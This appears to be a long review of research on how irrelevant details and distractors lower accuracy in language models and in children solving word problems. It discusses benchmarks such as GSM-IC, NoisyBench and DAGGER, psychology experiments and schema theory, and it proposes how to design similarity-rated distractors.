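By 2025, GSM-IC had become too easy to be informative. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, kept high accuracy on GSM-IC even when they reasoned at length. The benchmark had been public for two years by then, so some of the models may have trained on it.

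Gema and colleagues therefore wrote new questions that are trivial without the distractors. In a typical one, you have an apple and an orange, and the question is how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. They insert one to five distractors between the setup and the question, either irrelevant statements full of numbers, such as probabilities, or irrelevant snippets of Python code.

Models got almost all the questions with numerical statements right when they reasoned little or not at all. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% on these questions, and to about 80% on the questions with code. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the questions with numerical statements. In their written reasoning, the models tried to use everything in the prompt, and some reached the simple answer before going back to the distractors, which may be why accuracy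 fell with longer reasoning.

DeepSeek R1 had the most dramatic result, but it is hard to interpret. When Gema and colleagues set no limit on its reasoning, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length, accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. A model may write more because it is already going wrong, so the extra length may not have caused the errors. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1's accuracy on these questions did not fall in the same way. Claude Opus 4's accuracy did, so longer reasoning was probably part of the cause for that model.

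OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced these models. Results from 2026 suggest that short texts cause fewer problems now, though open models remain weaker. In *GSM-Noise*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant details and badly formed text to school problems to make them resemble real users' untidy questions. The noise hurt open models such as Llama and Qwen more than closed models. Having a model tidy up the problem before solving it helped, with gains of 2–12% from prompting alone and 3–25% from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

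The most striking evidence of robustness in open models comes from a logic test. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) gave sixteen open models a starting fact and a chain of four rules of the form "if A then B", and asked whether the last item in the chain was true. It then added up to 128 irrelevant rules about other items. All the items had meaningless random names.

Most models stayed stable up to 32 irrelevant rules. Nine of the sixteen never fell below 95% accuracy, and six of those made no mistakes at 128 irrelevant rules. The worst result was 65% (13 of 20 puzzles) for DeepSeek-R1 14B at 64 rules. Because each level had only 20 puzzles, that model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The perfect scores are also uncertain, because a model that fails one puzzle in twenty on average would often solve all 20.

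The distractors were very different in the logic test, where small open models could ignore 128 irrelevant rules, and in GSM-DC, where GPT-4.1 did very badly with only 15 distractors. The irrelevant rules shared no names with the chain, so a model could find the four useful rules by following the names. In GSM-DC, a distractor could be the sum of three quantities that the model needed, and just calculating it counted as an error.

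Another test by Islam and colleagues suggests how some models did so well. They added a statement contradicting a step in the middle of the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as the right answer. The two largest instruction-tuned models, which are trained to give short, direct answers, had been perfect with 128 irrelevant rules. On the contradiction test, they scored 0.0% and 0.3%, nearly always following the chain anyway. The prompt didn't explain what to do about a contradiction, so these scores may exaggerate the weakness. Still, a model that follows the chain and skips everything else will do very well with irrelevant rules and very badly when one of the other statements matters.

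### Scattered information, long documents and tools

Extra material does more damage when it is mixed in with the useful sentences than when it is added as a separate block. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, put a word problem among other complete word problems, then repeated the question they wanted answered. Although the five open models they tested were small (4 to 14 billion parameters), maths accuracy held up fairly well as the number of extra problems rose moderately. Accuracy was lower when the extra problems resembled the target.

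The researchers then kept the same sentences but changed their order. Accuracy on the maths problems was 89.5% with the sentences in order, 76.3% when they were shuffled within each problem, and 55.1% when the sentences of all the problems were shuffled together. The first drop, of 13 points, may reflect the difficulty of reading a jumbled problem, since the order of events matters in a story. The further drop of 21 points comes from having to pick the right sentences out of a mixture. A benchmark that always adds its distractors in one place would miss this second drop.

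Tests on long documents show a similar difference. In the original "needle in a haystack" test, researchers hide one fact in a long text and ask the model to find it. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) says that recent models almost always pass this test, but that accuracy drops sharply when the model needs many facts from different parts of the text.

Newer tests hide the target among text that resembles it. In MRCR v2, described in *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), a user makes the same request several times in a long conversation, and the model must reproduce one particular reply. Because the other replies answer the same request, the model has to keep track of the order of the replies. *Lost in the Noise* reports that even random, unrelated documents can sharply reduce the accuracy of reasoning models.

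Many models now work as agents that can use tools such as web search or code execution. An unneeded tool can act like an unneeded number, because its presence suggests that the model should use it. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) treats this as a problem of exposure, since showing an agent a tool that seems related to the request but isn't needed for the current step can make the agent less reliable.

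*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) isolates the effect of a related but unnecessary tool as a distraction test would, by having models answer the same question with and without it. The benchmark has 500 pairs of queries from 10 fields of knowledge. Checking only whether a model leaves the tool alone would miss some failures, because a model may correctly ignore the tool but decline to answer a question it could have answered without the tool present.

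False information from a tool is a different problem from distraction. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with tools that returned plausible but wrong results, and on average the models adopted 68.0% of the corrupted web search results. A solver can believe the irrelevant detail that Leo has 7 pencils and still answer 19, but a model that believes a false search result will usually get the answer wrong. The 68.0% figure measures misplaced trust and shouldn't count as evidence of distraction.

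### Images

Pictures often contain irrelevant details, and models are worse at ignoring them. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) took 800 questions about charts, diagrams, photographs and other images, and used an image generator to add a true but irrelevant detail to each image. Human reviewers kept the 506 cases in which the detail was plausible and left the answer unchanged.

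GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7.5 points on the altered pictures and GPT-5's fell by 3.6, a net loss of about 18 questions for GPT-5. Two open models lost less accuracy than versions of them with extra training in reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points, while five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points and its reasoning version lost 4.0.

When Sun and colleagues blurred the pictures or added visual noise, the reasoning versions lost about as much accuracy as the models they were built on, so they weren't simply worse at seeing. Their wrong answers often mentioned the added irrelevant detail and treated it as evidence. This fits what Gema and colleagues found in text, where longer reasoning gave Claude Opus 4 more opportunity to use irrelevant information.

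### The newest models

The text studies from 2026 provide little evidence about the strongest closed models. Islam and colleagues ran all their models on their own computers, and Gupta and colleagues needed access to the models' internal workings, which companies don't offer for closed models. GPT-5, the strongest model that Sun and colleagues tested on images, dates from 2025.

The nearest evidence comes from Kelly and colleagues, who tested 18 models in late 2026 on 544 questions that are easy for people. They kept only questions that a model from earlier in the year had got wrong at least once. The five best new models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers.

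Although these tests don't measure distraction, they make it unlikely that one unrelated sentence in a short problem would lower the newest models' scores much. A small loss could still matter to someone who relies on a model every day. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into sets of four close variants and estimated the share of sets for which a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. That share averaged 85.8% for the five best models. A distractor that causes one mistake in sixteen attempts would hardly affect the score on a benchmark that asks each question once.

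## Does a distractor hurt more when it resembles the needed information?

The distractors that hurt models most, in benchmarks such as GSM-NoOp and GSM-DC, closely resembled the information the models needed. Many small open models coped with 128 irrelevant logic rules that shared no names with the useful ones. Similarity could explain the difference, but the benchmarks also differ in length, wording and arithmetic, so comparing them can't show whether it does. Psychologists and a few AI researchers have varied similarity on purpose.

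### The features children compare

Littlefield and Rieser (1993), in *Semantic Features of Similarity and Children's Strategies*, studied how children decide which quantities in a story belong to the question. They looked at four features that quantities can share: the actor, the action, the object being counted and the unit. A child can compare each quantity's features with the question's and drop the quantities that don't match.

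In the pencil problem, the 12 km to the shop doesn't match the question on any feature, while a child can reject Leo's 7 pencils only by checking the actor. If children work this way, a distractor should be harder to reject when it shares more features with the question, because the child has fewer mismatches to notice.

Comparing features can also go wrong. The 4 short pencils match on actor, object and unit, so a child comparing these features has no reason to leave them out. The 3 in the base problem is the number of boxes, so a child who kept only numbers of pencils would throw away a number the solution needs. A child also has to know how the quantities are related.

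Mismatched features may help explain why Hickendorff found such a small loss. In the cycling problem, the extra number counted countries while the needed numbers counted cyclists. If the extra numbers in the other problems were as easy to tell apart from the needed ones, pupils could have used the mismatch to rule them out.

Tempting distractors may also trouble children outside arithmetic. In the analogy "bird is to nest as dog is to what?", the answer is "kennel", but "bone" also goes with "dog". Thibaut, French and Vezneva (2010), in *Cognitive load and semantic analogies*, proposed that a child has to inhibit related words like "bone" to choose by the relation. Guarino, Wakefield and colleagues (2022), in *Why do children struggle on analogical reasoning tasks?*, tracked the eyes of children and adults as they solved analogies between pictured scenes. Differences in how the two groups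 looked at the distractors predicted how well they did, but how much they prioritised relations did not. Work on verbal analogies had found age differences in how much people prioritised relations, so the researchers concluded that the format of a problem matters. That is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these results to arithmetic.

### Letters, displays and sentences

Psychologists have found in several simpler tasks that similar distractors do more harm, but "similar" has meant something different in each.

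The flanker task comes from Eriksen and Eriksen (1974). Participants moved a lever one way if the target letter was H or K and the other way if it was S or C. They knew where the target would appear, so they didn't have to search for it. The researchers varied the letters on either side of the target and the spacing between them. People were slowest when the neighbouring letters called for the opposite response, as when S's surrounded an H, and this slowdown shrank as the spacing increased.

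People had little trouble responding to an H among other H's, even though the neighbours were identical to it. They slowed down most when the neighbours were also letters from the task but required a different response. Similarly, someone solving an arithmetic problem is ready to use any number in it, so an extra one can prompt an unnecessary calculation.

In visual search, people look for a target among other items on a display. Duncan and Humphreys (1989) proposed that the search gets harder as the other items look more like the target, and also as they look less like each other. For example, a red tie is easy to find among white shirts, harder among pink ties, and harder still among ties in pink, orange and maroon. Variety among the other items matters little if none of them resembles the target.

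A benchmark that adds one sentence per problem can't test the effect of variety among distractors. Islam and colleagues added irrelevant logic rules that all had the same form and used names unlike those in the useful chain. In visual search, this would be an easy case. The comparison describes the result but doesn't explain it, because a language model reading a list of rules isn't scanning a display.

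Research on memory for sentences comes closest to word problems. Readers find "the banker that the barber praised" harder than "the banker that praised the barber". Gordon, Hendrick and Johnson (2001) found that the difference in difficulty shrank when a name such as "Joe" replaced "the barber". They took this as evidence that two descriptions of the same type interfere with each other in memory.

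Van Dyke and McElree (2006) tested whether words held in memory interfere with reading when they fit a later verb. Participants memorised three words, such as "table", "sink" and "truck", and then read a sentence about a boat that a man had either sailed or fixed. People can fix all three objects but can't sail any of them. Readers slowed down at "fixed", apparently because the memorised words also suited that verb. The words were equally similar to "boat" in both versions, so the slowdown depended on how well they fitted the verb, which readers used to retrieve its object from memory. Mertzen and colleagues later tested for the same kind of interference in English, German and Russian and found evidence against it, so this result is less secure than the other two.

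If it holds, a distractor's resemblance to the wording of the question should matter as well as its resemblance to the needed facts. A solver who reads "How many does she have left?" looks back for things that somebody has, and "Leo has 7 pencils" fits that description better than a sentence about pencils in a shop window would.

### Facts and operations

A distractor can resemble the facts that the solver needs, or it can suggest a plausible way to use a number. *What Makes Word Problem-Solving Difficult?* (Doz, Cotič and Passolunghi, 2024) reviews research on words that suggest an operation. If Mary ate 7 cookies and Kate ate 2 more than Mary, "more" suggests the correct operation, addition, and Kate ate 9. If Mary ate 7 cookies and *she* ate 2 more than Kate, the correct operation is subtraction, and Kate ate 5. The second problem is harder, and the most common mistake is to add.

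The cookie problem contains no irrelevant number, so its difficulty can't come from a resemblance between needed and unneeded facts. The word "more" prompts the solver to translate directly, and the solver has to inhibit that response. An added sentence could have the same effect. For example, "Leo has 7 pencils" and "Leo lost 7 pencils" have the same person, object and unit, but "lost" also suggests subtracting. The experiments with the architect's sketches varied a different resemblance, between the extra number and a tempting wrong answer.

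The four distractors in the pencil problem differ in all these respects at once:

| | Rain | Shop, 12 km | Leo's 7 pencils | Four short pencils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | none | none | Mira's friend | Mira |
| Object and unit | none | distance in km | pencils | pencils |
| Action or state | raining | being far away | having | being shorter |
| Operation suggested | none | none in particular | adding | subtracting |

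The sentences share more with the needed information from left to right, but they don't form a clean scale because each step changes several things. The shop sentence adds a number, and the Leo sentence adds a person, the right object and a verb from the question. The short pencils belong to the right person, but they are part of the 19 rather than a separate set. If a model answered correctly with the shop sentence but not with the Leo sentence, a tester couldn't tell which change was responsible.

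### Topic, names and number size in GSM-IC

Shi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by varying topic, names and number size independently. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. The off-topic distractor gives somebody's shoe size, and the in-topic one says how many kilometres somebody rides to the bus station every day. That person is either connected with Jeanne, such as her neighbour, or a stranger, such as Ada. The number is either similar in size to the others or far larger, such as 5,000.

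With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 solved 63.1% of the variants with in-topic distractor sentences and 80.7% of those with off-topic ones. It solved 68.3% when the sentence mentioned someone connected with a character and 76.6% when it didn't. It solved 70.2% when the number in the sentence was similar in size to those in the problem and 74.6% when it wasn't.

Shi and colleagues also tested two other prompting methods and a second OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. In least-to-most prompting, the model first breaks the problem into smaller questions and then answers them in order. In program prompting, it writes a short Python program that calculates the answer. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when the added sentence was more similar to the problem:

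| Model and prompting method | Same topic | Connected person | Similar number |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, chain of thought | 17.6 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| code-davinci-002, least-to-most | 12.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| code-davinci-002, program | 19.4 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| text-davinci-003, chain of thought | 9.6 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| text-davinci-003, least-to-most | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Sentences on the same topic did more harm in every row, but the extra harm ranged from 1.5 to 19.4 points. Mentioning a person connected to the problem made a clear difference in only two rows. The size of the number hardly mattered, as Shi and colleagues also conclude. The sizes of these effects depend on the model and prompt, so the 17.6 points are not a general estimate of the extra harm from on-topic distractors.

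Least-to-most prompting may have reduced the effect of names because the model had to identify the information it needed before it calculated. Shi and colleagues suggest that this method leads a model towards relevant sub-questions. But with text-davinci-003, names made almost no difference under either method.

The comparison between topics has weaknesses too. The sentences can differ in length, as in Jeanne's problem, where the in-topic sentence has ten words when the person is called Jack and the off-topic sentence has seven. "In-topic" also covers very different degrees of resemblance. A ride to the bus station has little to do with tickets except the word "ride". In the soap problem, the neighbour's shopping trip every 10 months shares an action and a unit with Maria's need for a new bar every 2 months. Averaging the two hides any difference between the effects of a loose connection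 and a close one.

The comparison of number sizes mixes similarity with plausibility. A shoe size of 5,000 is absurd, so a solver might dismiss the sentence or might stop to puzzle over it. Either reaction could hide an effect of the number's size.

Ordinary text can be far more confusing than any of these added sentences. Shi and colleagues also tested models on questions about American football reports, where the irrelevant information is already in the passage. One report mentions a 27-yard touchdown run, a 9-yard fumble return for a touchdown, a 12-yard touchdown pass, a 32-yard field goal and an 11-yard touchdown. All five numbers are lengths of scoring plays in yards. The model has to add the lengths of the shortest touchdown run and the longest touchdown pass. The worked solution adds 9 and 12, which counts the fumble return as a run, though a football fan might well use 11 instead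 of 9. The best prompt reached 74.4% accuracy on these questions. We can't tell how much the extra numbers lowered accuracy without a version of the reports that leaves out the irrelevant plays.

### Related people and things in DAGGER

*DAGGER* (January 2026) tested distractors that are much more similar to the needed facts. The researchers had a language model write sentences to add to each of 1,250 Bangla word problems. GPT-4.1 and a native speaker with mathematical training then checked that the answers hadn't changed.

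Each problem received three kinds of distractor. Related-entity distractors give a count of the things the question asks about, but for someone or something else, as in "Her friend Leo has 7 pencils." Orthogonal-attribute distractors give a property that the question doesn't ask about, such as "Each pencil is 18 cm long." Null-effect events are things that someone planned but didn't do, or did and then undid, such as "Mira picks up 2 more boxes but puts them back." The short pencils don't fit neatly into any of these kinds, because 4 is a number of pencils but the sentence is about their length.

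Related-entity distractors did the most harm, with error rates from 46% to 94% across groups of models. The ranges were 24% to 81% for orthogonal attributes and 27% to 86% for null-effect events. These rates include mistakes that the models would have made without any distractor. But the checks removed only 65 of a possible 3,750 variants, so the three kinds of distractor use almost the same base problems, and the gaps between them are unlikely to come from differences in the difficulty of those problems.

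Comparing features would predict part of this pattern. An orthogonal attribute usually has a different unit, which the solver can notice, while Leo's pencils have the right object and the right unit. The null-effect events don't fit so well. Two boxes that Mira picks up and puts back match the needed information on actor, object and action, yet such sentences did less harm than sentences about someone else. One possible reason is that "puts them back" makes it explicit that nothing has changed. In GSM-NoOp, nothing in the text indicates that the smaller kiwis still count, and the losses were very large. The number of shared features may matter less than whether the wording gives the solver a reason to reject the distractor.

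The variants contained 2.7 distractors on average. If one kind of variant tended to contain more numbers than another, that would also affect the comparison. The models were small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and most scored far lower in Bangla than the best models do on English school problems. The ranking of the three kinds is a good hypothesis to test on stronger models, but the error rates don't indicate how those models would do.

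### Related documents that may mislead

The largest differences come from *Lost in the Noise* (January 2026), which introduced the NoisyBench benchmark. The benchmark runs 11 existing tests in four conditions: clean, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a closely related text that a language model wrote after seeing the question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) averaged 77.8% on the clean tests, 70.8% with random documents, 62.5% with random chats and 48.0% with the related texts. All seven models had their lowest average with the related texts.

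These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to low scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary averages are 80.2% clean, 74.2% with random documents and 57.0% with related texts. The loss from related texts is then about 23 points instead of about 30, but still nearly four times the loss from random documents.

The averages also hide large differences between the tests. These are some of the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in percent:

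| Test | Clean | Random document | Related text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultihopRAG (questions that need several documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| MuSiQue (the same) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| BBEH-Mini (reasoning puzzles) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 35.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| AIME 2025 (a mathematics contest) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 |

In the contest, the related text did no more harm than a random document. The two-point difference is too small to be meaningful because the contest has only 30 questions a year. Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b also did slightly better with the related text, though DeepSeek-R1 did much worse (41.4%, against 69.8% with a random document). On the science questions, the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 60.7% with related text and only 39.9% with random documents. If similarity were harmful in itself, related text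 should have done more harm than random documents on these tests too.

The loss is greatest in tasks such as MultihopRAG and MuSiQue, where the model has to find its answer in the documents and a related text can supply a wrong one. Suppose the question is which year a bridge opened, one document correctly gives 1932, and an added text gives 1934 for the same bridge. A model that answers 1934 has relied on false evidence, as models did with the corrupted search results, rather than simply being distracted. An added text that gives 1934 for a different bridge would be just as similar to the needed information, and it would be a proper distractor.

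The researchers checked the related texts and removed 2.7% of the examples to make sure none of the added material helped the model. That check wouldn't catch a text that asserts a wrong answer, so the 23-point gap between random documents and related texts may come from similarity, false claims or both. The large loss on the reasoning puzzles suggests that documents alone may not be to blame, since those questions don't depend on looking something up. A follow-up study could separate the causes by sorting the related texts into those that conflict with the correct answer and those that don't, then comparing the scores for each group.

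### A similarity scale that people have rated

In GSM-IC, the researchers' templates determined which sentences counted as similar. In the other two benchmarks, a language model wrote the similar text, following the researchers' instructions. None of the three papers describes asking people to rate how similar each distractor was to the needed information. Without such ratings, the claim that more similar distractors hurt more can become circular, because researchers may judge a sentence to be similar only after seeing that it caused mistakes.

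A better test would begin with sentences that differ in one feature at a time. Three additions to the pencil problem could be "Mira has 7 stamps", "Leo has 7 pencils" and "Leo has 7 stamps". All three have four words, the same verb and the same number. Comparing the last two shows how much the right object hurts performance when the actor is wrong, and comparing the first and last shows how much the right actor hurts performance when the object is wrong. The fourth combination, "Mira has 7 pencils", can't serve as a distractor because it either contradicts the story or changes the answer.

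A distractor can only be so similar to the needed information, because a sentence that matches it on every feature is no longer irrelevant. Sentences just short of a full match are often ambiguous. "Last year Mira had 7 pencils" differs only in time, but a careful reader may wonder whether she still has some of them. Raters should therefore judge how similar a sentence is separately from whether it could change the answer, and the designer should drop any sentence that might.

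A designer needs to vary the operation that a sentence suggests separately from the similarity of its actor and object. For example, "Leo lost 7 pencils" can be compared with "Leo has 7 pencils", which differs only in the verb. If both factors change together, the results will have the same ambiguity as the table of four pencil sentences.

The next step is to have people rate the sentences. The raters shouldn't have written the sentences or know how any model did. The wording of the question also matters. Ichien et al. (2023) describe experiments in which people compared a standard with two options, one that shared its relations and one that shared its features. People tended to choose the option with shared relations as both more similar to the standard and more different from it. So a designer can't ask some raters how similar two things are and others how different they are, then treat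 one answer as the reverse of the other.

Asking only for overall similarity also leaves each rater to decide what counts as similar. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus review evidence that superficial features, such as the story line, often remind people of earlier problems, alongside or instead of the underlying structure. Some raters would judge Leo's pencils by the shared word and others by how the 7 could be used in the calculation. Separate ratings for actor, object, unit and action would show these choices and let a designer check whether the raters agree on each.

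Raters should not predict how confusing a sentence will be, because a scale built from their predictions could correlate with a model's mistakes even if similarity played no part in them. Automatic measures, such as counting shared words, are cheaper than raters, and a designer could use them for a large benchmark after checking them against human ratings on a sample.

If each base problem has distractor sentences rated for similarity, a tester can compare accuracy across levels of similarity within the same problem. A steady decline in accuracy as similarity increases would suggest that each shared feature adds some difficulty. A sudden drop once the object and unit match would suggest that the solver relies only on units to reject irrelevant numbers. Children and adults could also solve the same variants, which would allow a direct comparison between their losses in accuracy and a model's.

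## Does knowing the type of problem protect the solver?

A solver who checks an extra number feature by feature can still be misled by the short pencils, which match the question on actor, object and unit. Someone who recognises the type of problem knows which quantities it needs, so they can look for those and ignore the rest. Psychologists call this stored knowledge of a problem type a schema. It should make a solver harder to distract, though some distractors may mislead people because of the schemas they have.

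### Filling the slots

*Implementing Schema Instruction to Support Young Children With Word Problems* (Hardy, Powell and Saglam-Ak, 2026) describes three schemas for addition and subtraction. In a Total problem, parts combine into a whole. In a Difference problem, the solver compares a larger amount with a smaller one. In a Change problem, a starting amount goes up or down to a new amount. Each schema has slots for its quantities, and any of them can be the unknown.

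The problem about Mira's pencils is a Change problem, because she has some and gives some away. The Change schema has slots for the start, the change and the end. The 5 pencils she gives away fill the change slot, and the solver has to find the end, but the text doesn't state the start. To find the start, the solver needs a second schema, for equal groups, with slots for the number of groups, the size of each group and the total. The 3 boxes and the 8 pencils per box fill the first two slots and give a total of 24, which goes into the start slot of the Change schema. The end is therefore 24 − 5 = 19.

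Once every slot is full, the solver can drop whatever is left over. All three slots of the Change schema concern Mira's pencils, so neither the 12 km to the shop nor Leo's 7 pencils fits in any of them.

Accounts like this are precise enough to run on a computer. Fletcher's *Understanding and solving arithmetic word problems*, from the 1980s, describes WORDPRO, a program that carries out Kintsch and Greeno's 1985 theory of how people understand and solve simple word problems. A working program shows that the theory's steps are enough to solve the problems, but not that children follow them.

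A problem's slots may also leave out the effect of its story. Gros, Thibaut and Sander (2020), in *Semantic congruence in arithmetic*, argue that existing theories do not fully account for how a story's meaning constrains the way people represent the problem. If so, two problems with the same slots can differ in difficulty, and a test designer can't predict a distractor's effect from the slots alone.

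### Numbers and keywords

A solver who relies on direct translation, turning a problem's numbers and keywords straight into arithmetic, has no schema with slots to fill and so no reason to leave a number out. In *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, Hegarty et al. (1995) proposed that unsuccessful solvers use this shortcut, while successful ones build a situation model and plan their solution from it. To test this, the researchers compared where the two groups looked and how well they later remembered the problems' meaning and exact wording. A person who has pictured the situation should remember what happened in it, even after forgetting the wording.

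Problems with a misleading keyword show the difference. In the cookie problem where Mary ate 2 more than Kate, the word "more" leads many solvers to add when they should subtract. Psychologists call this mistake a reversal error, and they use the term "consistency effect" for the extra errors and solving time that such wording causes.

*The consistency effect depends on markedness* (van der Schoot, Bakker Arkema and colleagues, 2009) describes the successful solvers in the 1995 study as the people who made no errors on problems with misleading keywords. Because errors were used to identify the successful solvers, they can't also serve as evidence about strategy. The case for two strategies has to rest on the eye movements and the memory test.

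Van der Schoot and colleagues then looked for the two strategies in Dutch children aged 10 to 12. From a group of 60, they tracked the eye movements of the 20 who made the fewest errors and the 20 who made the most. When the misleading words were "more than", the weaker children spent longer rereading the important information but made no more errors than the stronger ones. When the words were "less than", which people find harder to process, the weaker children made more errors and did not do the extra rereading. The researchers concluded that weaker solvers can build a model of the situation but do so only when the wording is easy enough. If they are right, children fall back on direct translation when the wording is hard, and the same child may resist a distractor in a plainly worded problem but use the distractor in a harder one.

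The stronger children also had better reading comprehension and more working memory capacity, so a comparison of 40 children sorted by their scores is weak evidence that a schema made the difference.

A problem can contain both extra numbers and misleading keywords. In an example from Hardy and colleagues, Maelia is taking three classes, has 17 pages to read for a class and has read 13. The question is how many more pages she needs to read. The answer is 4, but a child who responds to "more" by adding will get 30, and one who also adds the number of classes will get 33.

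### Text editing

Direct translation can produce right answers too, so Renae Low and Ray Over (1990) used a task that requires no calculation. In *Text Editing of Algebraic Word Problems*, they asked tenth graders to say whether each problem contained sufficient, missing or irrelevant information. A sufficient problem contains only the information needed to solve it, an irrelevant one also contains something extra, and a missing one lacks something needed. In some versions of the task, students then repair the faulty problems by adding or deleting information, which is why the task is called text editing.

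Low and Over ran three studies and found that students who did well at text editing also tended to remember algebra problems better and to judge more accurately whether two problems were similar or different. Both results make sense if text editing draws on schemas, since a person who knows a problem's type has a framework for remembering it and can see past its story.

Text-editing scores also correlated with scores on tests of general mathematical ability, even after Low and Over controlled for verbal ability. The control matters because differences in reading ability would make scores on any two tests of written problems correlate. But the correlation doesn't show that students relied on stored knowledge of problem types, because a student who is good at mathematics could work out what each problem needs from scratch.

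Later researchers extended the task beyond algebra. In *Assessing schematic knowledge of introductory probability theory* (2005), Birney, Fogarty and Plank gave 90 undergraduates on a statistics course three tasks: classifying 10 pairs of probability problems as similar or different, text-editing 15 problems, and solving 10 more. Text editing tended to be easier than solving. Classification and text-editing scores both correlated with solving scores, but only the text-editing problems with missing information predicted solving over and above the other measures.

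This matters for distraction benchmarks, whose problems all contain irrelevant information rather than missing information. One possible explanation is that students can often spot irrelevant information without knowing the problem type, because a sentence about a shop looks out of place among sentences about pencils. They can notice missing information only if they know what the problem should include. But the 15 problems were split three ways, so there were few of each kind, and the difference between kinds could be partly due to chance.

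Text editing seems to work better as a test than as a way of teaching. Some researchers, including Low and colleagues (1994), claimed that practising it improves problem solving even without practice in solving problems. *Schema Induction through Evaluation and Correction* (Estey, 2015) tested this by randomly assigning adults recruited online to text editing or to ordinary practice on basic probability problems. The text-editing group neither improved more nor learned more efficiently. Estey suggests that anyone who can classify a problem correctly probably already has the schema.

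### Does teaching schemas help?

If schemas protect solvers, children who learn them should become harder to distract. Hardy and colleagues found 13 experimental studies of schema teaching in the first two grades, with about 2,100 children in all. Teachers or researchers typically taught the children to name a problem's type before solving it and to fill in a diagram or an equation for that type.

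The children improved, mostly on problems like those they had practised. In the largest study, with 1,102 second graders, the children took a test of the problem types taught in the schema lessons. Those who learned schemas scored 0.86 standard deviations above those who had ordinary lessons. On two broader tests the advantage was 0.15 and 0.05, neither statistically significant. The researchers attributed the smaller gains to the multiple-choice format and to the multiplication, division and fractions that the lessons hadn't covered. The theory would predict such narrow gains, because a schema for Change problems can't help much with fractions.

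The review provides much less evidence about distraction. Only five of the 13 studies used problems with what the reviewers call superficial features, a category that groups irrelevant information with charts and problems that combine several types. Because the effect sizes are for whole tests, they don't show whether the children got better at leaving out irrelevant numbers or only at choosing between adding and subtracting.

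### Two opposite predictions

Schema theory predicts that a solver who has found the right schema will ignore a distractor that fits none of its slots. This may be why an irrelevant detail about sketches had little effect on undergraduates solving a problem that required multiplying floors by feet.

It also predicts that a distractor will do more harm if it fits a slot in a schema the problem doesn't call for, because the solver then has a ready use for the number. The two usual wrong answers to the Leo version arise this way. A solver who treats the story as a Total problem adds Leo's 7 pencils to Mira's 19 and gets 26, while one who treats it as a Difference problem subtracts and gets 12. The short pencils are even more dangerous because they can mislead a solver who has picked the right type. Change problems can include more than one change, so a solver can put the 4 into a second change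 slot, subtract it and get 15 while still using the right schema.

Together, the two predictions could explain almost any result, because researchers could say that the schema kept out any harmless distractor and that any harmful one fitted some other schema. A designer can avoid this by writing down, before anyone solves the problems, which slot of which schema each distractor could fill and what wrong answer would follow.

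As with the suggested operation, the designer should vary the slot while keeping the actor and object the same. For example, the pencil problem could include either "Mira lost 4 pencils before buying these" or "Mira wanted 4 pencils before buying these". Both sentences use the same number and are the same length, and neither affects the answer, because she can't have lost pencils from boxes she hadn't bought. Only the first looks like a change in how many pencils she has. If schemas matter, "lost" should produce more answers of 15 than "wanted".

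### Signs of schemas in language models

Language models also show a consistency effect. For *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024), Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues generated 500 pairs of problems that differed only in whether the keyword suggested the right operation. GPT-4 Turbo solved 90.4% of the problems with helpful keywords and 72.4% of those with misleading ones. The difference between the two kinds of problem was significant in 20 of 23 comparisons across models and prompts.

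Asking models to reason step by step usually raised their accuracy but widened the gap. Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat scored 16.4% and 11.8% without written reasoning, and 67.0% and 28.6% with it. Unlike children, the models did not have particular difficulty with sums that involve carrying or borrowing a digit.

Opedal and colleagues think the most likely cause is the training data. In three public collections of word problems, they found 15 comparisons with helpful keywords and only 3 with misleading ones. These counts are very small, and nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on. If the explanation is right, though, a model could show the same effect as a child who translates directly, just because people write one wording more often than the other. The researchers say they make no claim about whether models construct mental models.

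An experiment with GSM-NoOp, the benchmark that adds null-effect statements to school problems, comes closer to testing whether a model can use a known problem type to ignore an extra statement. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight worked examples of the very question they were about to answer, with different names and numbers and without the added statement. The model then had to solve the question with the statement included. These are the accuracies in percent:

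| Model | Original GSM8K problems | Added statement, standard examples | Added statement, eight examples of the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 76.0 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| Phi-3-medium-instruct | 87.3 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 44.5 | 16.2 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 12.1 | 4.7 | 48.3 |

The examples showed the models the type of problem, the slots to fill and the order of the steps. Llama3-8B and Phi-3-medium still did not improve, which Mirzadeh and colleagues take as a sign of deeper problems with reasoning. The two weaker models, however, improved greatly.

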